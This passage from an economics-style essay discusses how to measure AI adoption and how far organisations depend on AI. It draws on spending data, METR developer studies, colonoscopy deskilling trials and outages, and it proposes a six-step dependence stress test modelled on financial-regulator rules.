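where tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In October 2026 spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65 per cent while the average price per token fell by 21 per cent. If all the spending had been on tokens, the number of tokens would have risen by 1.0165/0.79 − 1, or 29 per cent. The number of paying firms rose by only about 2 per cent, so tokens per firm would have risen by about 26 per cent. Someone watching revenue would have seen almost no growth that month, and someone watching tokens would have seen a boom.

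Tokens are not a steady measure of work either. The average price falls when customers switch to cheaper models, but those models may need more tokens for the same task. An agent that reads the same files ten times uses more tokens than one that reads them once.

Revenue mostly reflects a few heavy users. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Firms in the top 1 per cent spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. Revenue could therefore double without any change at a typical firm. The number of weekly users, in contrast, gives heavy users too little weight, because someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who works with AI all day.

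Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8 to 6.3 per cent in about a year, close to Sunday's share of card transactions. He concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The data only partly support this. If weekly use tripled over that year, Sunday use still nearly doubled. An agent that answers customers without supervision would also be busiest when customers are at work.

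Payment data arrive quickly, but Ramp revises them. Its July 2026 figure for monthly AI spending per employee in the top 1 per cent was initially $7,401, according to TechInformed. The figure rose to $7,976 in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, after late transactions arrived, and to $9,873 in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, after Ramp added more AI vendors. Because some transactions arrive late, as some hospital reports do, spending can appear to fall in the newest month even when it hasn't. Spending initially appeared to fall by 10 per cent in August, and the later figures still imply a fall of about 13 per cent.

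### Combining a slow survey with a fast series

Researchers can estimate the level of AI use from a random-sample survey and the change since then from a data series that is updated more often, as in the correction to Google Flu Trends. Between surveys, they scale the estimate in proportion to that series.

The numbers in this example are invented. A survey finds that 30 per cent of workers use AI every week, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. Developers then publish an index of active accounts, which grows by 10 per cent a quarter. The number of accounts per user drifts at random, typically by 3 per cent a month, and nobody can see this drift between surveys.

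| Months since the survey | Account index | Estimated share of workers | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30% | ±2 |
| 3 | 110 | 33% | ±4 |
| 6 | 121 | 36% | ±6 |
| 12 | 146 | 44% | ±9 |

After a year, a second survey finds 38 per cent. Accounts per user must have risen by about 16 per cent, perhaps because people opened separate accounts for work and home. The analyst resets the level to 38 and spreads the correction over the year, which lowers the estimate for month 6 from 36 to about 34. With a survey every three months, the margin would have stayed within about 4 points. The margin would grow faster than in the table if the drift always went in the same direction.

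Ramp's data show how far off such an estimate can be. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) gives AI adoption in March as 50.4 per cent among its customers, alongside a government estimate of 18.9 per cent. Multiplying Ramp's October figure by the ratio of the government estimate to Ramp's March figure predicts that 21.3 per cent of all firms were using AI, but the Census survey found 24 to 25 per cent. Ramp's customers had adopted AI earlier, so fewer of them were left to start. Scaling the odds of adoption instead of the share allows for this and predicts about 23 per cent. Ramp also changed its methods during those months, so part of the remaining error may come from comparing different versions of its data.

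### What people say they gain

In some surveys, people report how much AI helps them. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It recruited them through GitHub, university directories, X and its own contacts, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed took part. About 70 per cent of participants were paid.

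The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Both can be true if people use some of the time AI saves on tasks that are worth less. Suppose someone used to spend 40 hours a week on work worth 1 unit an hour. With AI, they do 45 hours' worth of that work in 30 hours. They spend the other 10 hours on charts that would have taken 75 hours without AI but are worth only 5 units. They now do 120 hours' worth of tasks in 40 hours, which is 3 times as fast, but the value they produce is only 1.25 times as high, up from 40 units to 50.

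METR doubts that even the value figures are accurate. In its earlier trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the new survey. They may have been more realistic, or may have overcorrected. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

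The median participant also claimed they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI for a month. This is weak evidence, because METR had to estimate salaries with an AI model, and some answers exceeded the person's whole estimated pay. METR suggests actually taking AI away from some participants for a month.

### What a usable public series would require

Developers would have to share usage records without exposing their customers. They could count users and tasks on their own systems and pass on only totals, but even totals can reveal a single customer's usage. If ten firms in a county used 900 million tokens and another table shows 200 million for nine of them, the tenth used 700 million. Adding random noise of a few hundred million tokens to each county's figure would make this subtraction unreliable, and the noise would nearly cancel out in the national total.

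*Standard Deviations* (The Census Project, 2026) explains that a 2026 Commerce Department order bans the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, both of which the department runs, from adding noise to their statistics. APDU (2026), a group representing data users, says this leaves the agencies with two of the oldest and crudest methods for protecting privacy. Withholding figures dominated by one firm would protect privacy, but because AI spending is so concentrated, it could remove data on the places where firms use AI most.

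The companies would also need shared categories. One company's count of weekly users cannot be compared with another's count of monthly users, and conversations sorted by occupation cannot be added to messages sorted by topic. An agreed definition of an active user and a common list of tasks would solve most of these problems.

The use of AI inside other software is harder to measure. In a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, 54 per cent of AI users relied on features built into software they already had, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Software companies would have to report how often these features call a model, and model developers would have to exclude those calls from their own totals to avoid counting them twice.

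Finally, estimating the overall level of AI use requires a random sample. The Census survey could provide this for firms if the bureau kept its question stable and, whenever it had to change the wording, ran the old and new versions side by side for a time. A similar survey of individuals could ask permission to link their answers to usage records, which would show directly how many accounts each person has.

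### Why adoption does not reveal dependence

Even a perfect data series would measure how much AI is used, but not what would happen without it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86 per cent of businesses used AI, but only 18 per cent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 per cent of firms in four countries used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

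An organisation can depend heavily on AI while using it little. Suppose every employee of a marketing agency drafts emails with AI all day. If it stopped working, they would write the emails themselves and the agency might lose 5 per cent of its output. Suppose also that a freight company uses AI only a few hundred times a month, to fill in customs forms, but has dismissed the clerks who knew how to do it. Without AI, its lorries would stop at the border. The agency has more users, more tokens and a larger bill. Only a withdrawal test or a real outage would show that the freight company depends more on AI.

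## Testing how far society depends on AI

An organisation depends on an AI system to the extent that it would produce less without it. Let Y₁ be what it produces in a given period with the system, and Y₀ what it would produce in that period without it, using the staff, skills and substitutes it has today. Its dependence is

$$D = 1 - \frac{Y_0}{Y_1}.$$

The result depends on how long the withdrawal lasts. For example, an insurance office might settle 100 claims a day, 60 of them by AI.

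| Length of withdrawal | What the staff do | Claims settled, compared with normal | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | Carry on with their own claims | 40% | 60% |
| A day | Cancel meetings and work late | 65% | 35% |
| A month | Train new colleagues | 80% | 20% |

The harm can grow even as the percentage falls, because customers may forgive a day's delay but not a month's.

While the system works, managers can see Y₁ but not Y₀. A manager who says "we could go back" is estimating Y₀, usually from memories of when people did the work by hand. Like an asset's book value, this estimate may have been accurate once but is now out of date. Managers would not see this in the daily output figures, which stay the same when the last person who knew the old procedure leaves.

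Even users can misjudge what they would lose without AI. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. The participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. They postponed some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in their reading and writing, although some found that colleagues gave better help than the models. The researchers recruited people who relied heavily on AI, so the results don't represent typical workers. But the study may have missed the tasks that depended most on AI, because one participant would have refused to take part if she had had a coding assignment that week.

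### Doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

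*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors in the three months before and after AI was introduced.

| Period | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If *B* is the rate before AI, *N* the rate without it now and *W* the rate with it, then

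$$\underbrace{W-N}_{\text{dependence}} = \underbrace{(W-B)}_{\text{gain since adoption}} + \underbrace{(B-N)}_{\text{unaided loss}}.$$

In percentage points, that is 2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0. If AI caused all these changes, the centres came to depend on a tool that left them worse off than before. But the 2.9-point gap between days with and without AI could easily be due to chance.

The fall in unaided detection may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate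 of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study lacked data on how long doctors inspected the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

A heavier workload would have lowered detection on all days, with or without AI, so it could explain the fall from 28.4 per cent without any loss of skill. It is less likely to distort the comparison between AI days and other days, because both come from the same months.

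A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, and their rate afterwards was not significantly different from the original. However, the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

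Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using it altogether. If so, the Polish figures are a better guide to a sudden one-day failure of AI, and the Norwegian figures are a better guide to a long period without it.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR's trials of software developers work like small withdrawal tests, because they randomly select the tasks for which a developer may use AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. A second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, began in August 2025 (METR, 2026). Tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI among ten developers from the first trial and 4 per cent less among the new recruits, but both margins of error include zero.

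METR considers these figures unreliable because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

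Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, a saving of 67 per cent. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from a trial, the measured saving is 10 per cent (14.4 hours instead of 16), because the control group, the tasks done by hand, no longer represents the developer's work.

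Someone who refuses to work without AI may still be able to do so. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. An employer can avoid part of the problem by choosing the days without AI at random, after staff have committed to their tasks.

### Bans and outages

Unexpected outages avoid this bias because nobody can opt out of them. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the output of Italian users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, fell by about half for two business days and then recovered.

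Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that estimate with an analysis of more than 36,000 users in Italy and other European countries. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises the overall effect as insignificant, apart from a fall in the number of issues users resolved. Even a precise estimate would show only the effect of losing easy access to one product in early 2023, because Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN.

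The ban affected share prices too. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9 per cent worse than those in less exposed firms. The gap reflects what investors expected the ban to cost, which may differ greatly from the output firms lost.

Trading data cover much shorter interruptions. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compares five-minute periods and finds that small investors' trading volume was 5.6 per cent lower during ChatGPT outages. Singapore Management University reports a fall of roughly 10 per cent in another study of trading, and compares it with a fall of 3 to 7 per cent during a power cut. But the power cut affected only 0.5 per cent of American electricity customers, so the comparison doesn't mean that traders need ChatGPT more than electricity.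 An investor who waits an hour to buy a share may also lose nothing, so these studies are weak evidence of how much harm people would suffer without AI, though they are good evidence that people use it when they trade.

### What financial regulators already test

Banks in Britain have to plan for the loss of important services, whatever the cause. Under rules that took effect in 2022, a bank must identify the services whose failure could seriously harm customers or the financial system. It must also set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption it considers tolerable and has to include a time limit. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

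The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, test their systems, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. These rules can apply when an important service relies on AI, though they are not specific to it.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the British House of Commons urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests to help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026).

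The committee also criticised the slow start of the Critical Third Parties Regime. The regime lets regulators investigate technology companies that supply critical services to finance, but only once the government has designated them, as Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services* (2026) explains. More than a year after the regime began, the government had not designated any major AI or cloud provider, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

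The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA replied, and the committee published their answers on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026)). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank agreed that stress tests were useful and was already analysing AI scenarios to inform its wider stress tests. It was also working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests, and to simulate whether AI traders might all sell at once. Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could rise quickly. The Treasury was still gathering evidence on which providers to designate.

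One of the committee's two requests concerns market shocks caused by the decisions of AI systems, and the other concerns what happens if systems that society depends on stop working. Of the work Breeden describes, operational testing and the regime for critical suppliers come closest to a withdrawal test, but her letter does not commit the Bank to simulating the failure of a major AI provider.

### A dependence test in six steps

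A stress test for dependence on AI could combine the threshold from the resilience rules with the hypothetical shock from bank stress tests. The following example shows how it might work for the insurance office.

| Step | The office's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the critical function | Settling claims |
| 2. Measure the share that AI does | 60 of 100 claims a day |
| 3. Choose a withdrawal scenario | The AI provider fails without notice for one working day |
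| 4. Measure the fallback capacity | Staff can settle 25 extra claims |
| 5. Compare the loss with a threshold | 35 claims lost, limit 20 |
| 6. Require a remedy | Fallback for at least 15 more claims a day |

If AI does 60% of the office's work and the fallback can cover 25 percentage points of that, the loss is 35 points. The office could reduce the loss by training more staff, keeping older software ready or signing a contract with a second provider. It would then repeat the test. A regulator should set the maximum acceptable loss before seeing the result, so that the office can't choose a limit it already meets.

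The fallback figure needs the most scrutiny, just as a bank's starting capital does. If managers say their staff could settle 25 extra claims without AI, but the remaining staff can settle only 10, the true loss is 50 claims. Inspectors could check how many people have recently settled a claim by hand and whether the written procedures still work. They should count only claims that meet the usual standard, since people may work less carefully after losing AI, as the participants in South Korea did.

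A longer scenario also has to include the backlog. After five days the office would have 175 unsettled claims. If it could then settle 10 more than usual each day, clearing them would take another 18 working days.

### When everyone has the same backup

Suppose the office signs up with a second AI provider that can take over the missing 35 claims. It now passes the test with no loss. Four identical offices make the same arrangement with the same backup provider and also pass.

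Then the main provider fails, and all five offices switch on the same morning. They need capacity for 5 × 35 = 175 claims, but the backup provider has room for only 70. If it divides this equally, each office gets 14 and loses 21, which is over the limit of 20. With *n* identical offices and spare capacity *S*, the loss at each one is

$$a - f - \frac{S}{n},$$

as long as the backup provider cannot meet the whole demand. With ten offices, each would lose 28.

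No office could have found this problem by testing on its own. A supervisor could find it by collecting every firm's backup plans, much as DORA's registers collect supplier contracts, and simulating the same failure at all the firms. The simulation would also have to include the companies that the providers rely on. In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. If the offices' main and backup providers both relied on one such company, its failure would disable both, and each office would again lose 35 claims.

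Estimating dependence across a whole economy would require tests at a random sample of organisations, because those that volunteer would probably be those that expect to cope. Adding up the losses would miss effects on other organisations, such as a factory that stops because its freight company can't complete customs forms.

### The case against testing

A drill that switches off AI for a full day would reduce the office's output by 35 claims, or 0.14 per cent of a year's output if it works 250 days. An insurer can accept that loss, but a hospital can't justify missing cancers for the sake of a drill. It could instead ask doctors to review recorded examinations without AI, or study what happens during real outages.

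A small drill can also give the wrong answer. If the office has ten teams and switches off AI for only one, it loses 6 of its 100 daily claims. The office's spare capacity of 25 claims covers that loss, so the drill records no drop in output. Staff who know the date may also prepare for it. Small drills are useful for finding broken procedures, but multiplying their results by ten would badly understate the office's dependence on AI.

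Another objection is that AI providers are easy to replace, which is true for many tasks. One participant in South Korea preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok over asking another person for help. Switching is harder for a firm that has built its software around one model. The firm can find out whether it can switch by running its work on the alternative for a day.

Dependence can also be a sensible choice. If the office expects a one-day failure every year and a month-long failure every 20 years, it would lose about 0.22 per cent of its output a year on average, at the loss rates in the first table. If keeping enough spare staff cost 2 per cent, accepting the occasional loss would be much cheaper, and people accept similar risks with electricity.

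But this calculation includes only the office's own losses. A policyholder waiting for money to repair a roof is also harmed, and the office has little reason to plan for its competitors needing the same backup at the same time. Regulators therefore have good reason to require tests where a failure would seriously harm other people, but little reason to require them at, for example, a marketing agency whose staff would go back to writing their own emails.
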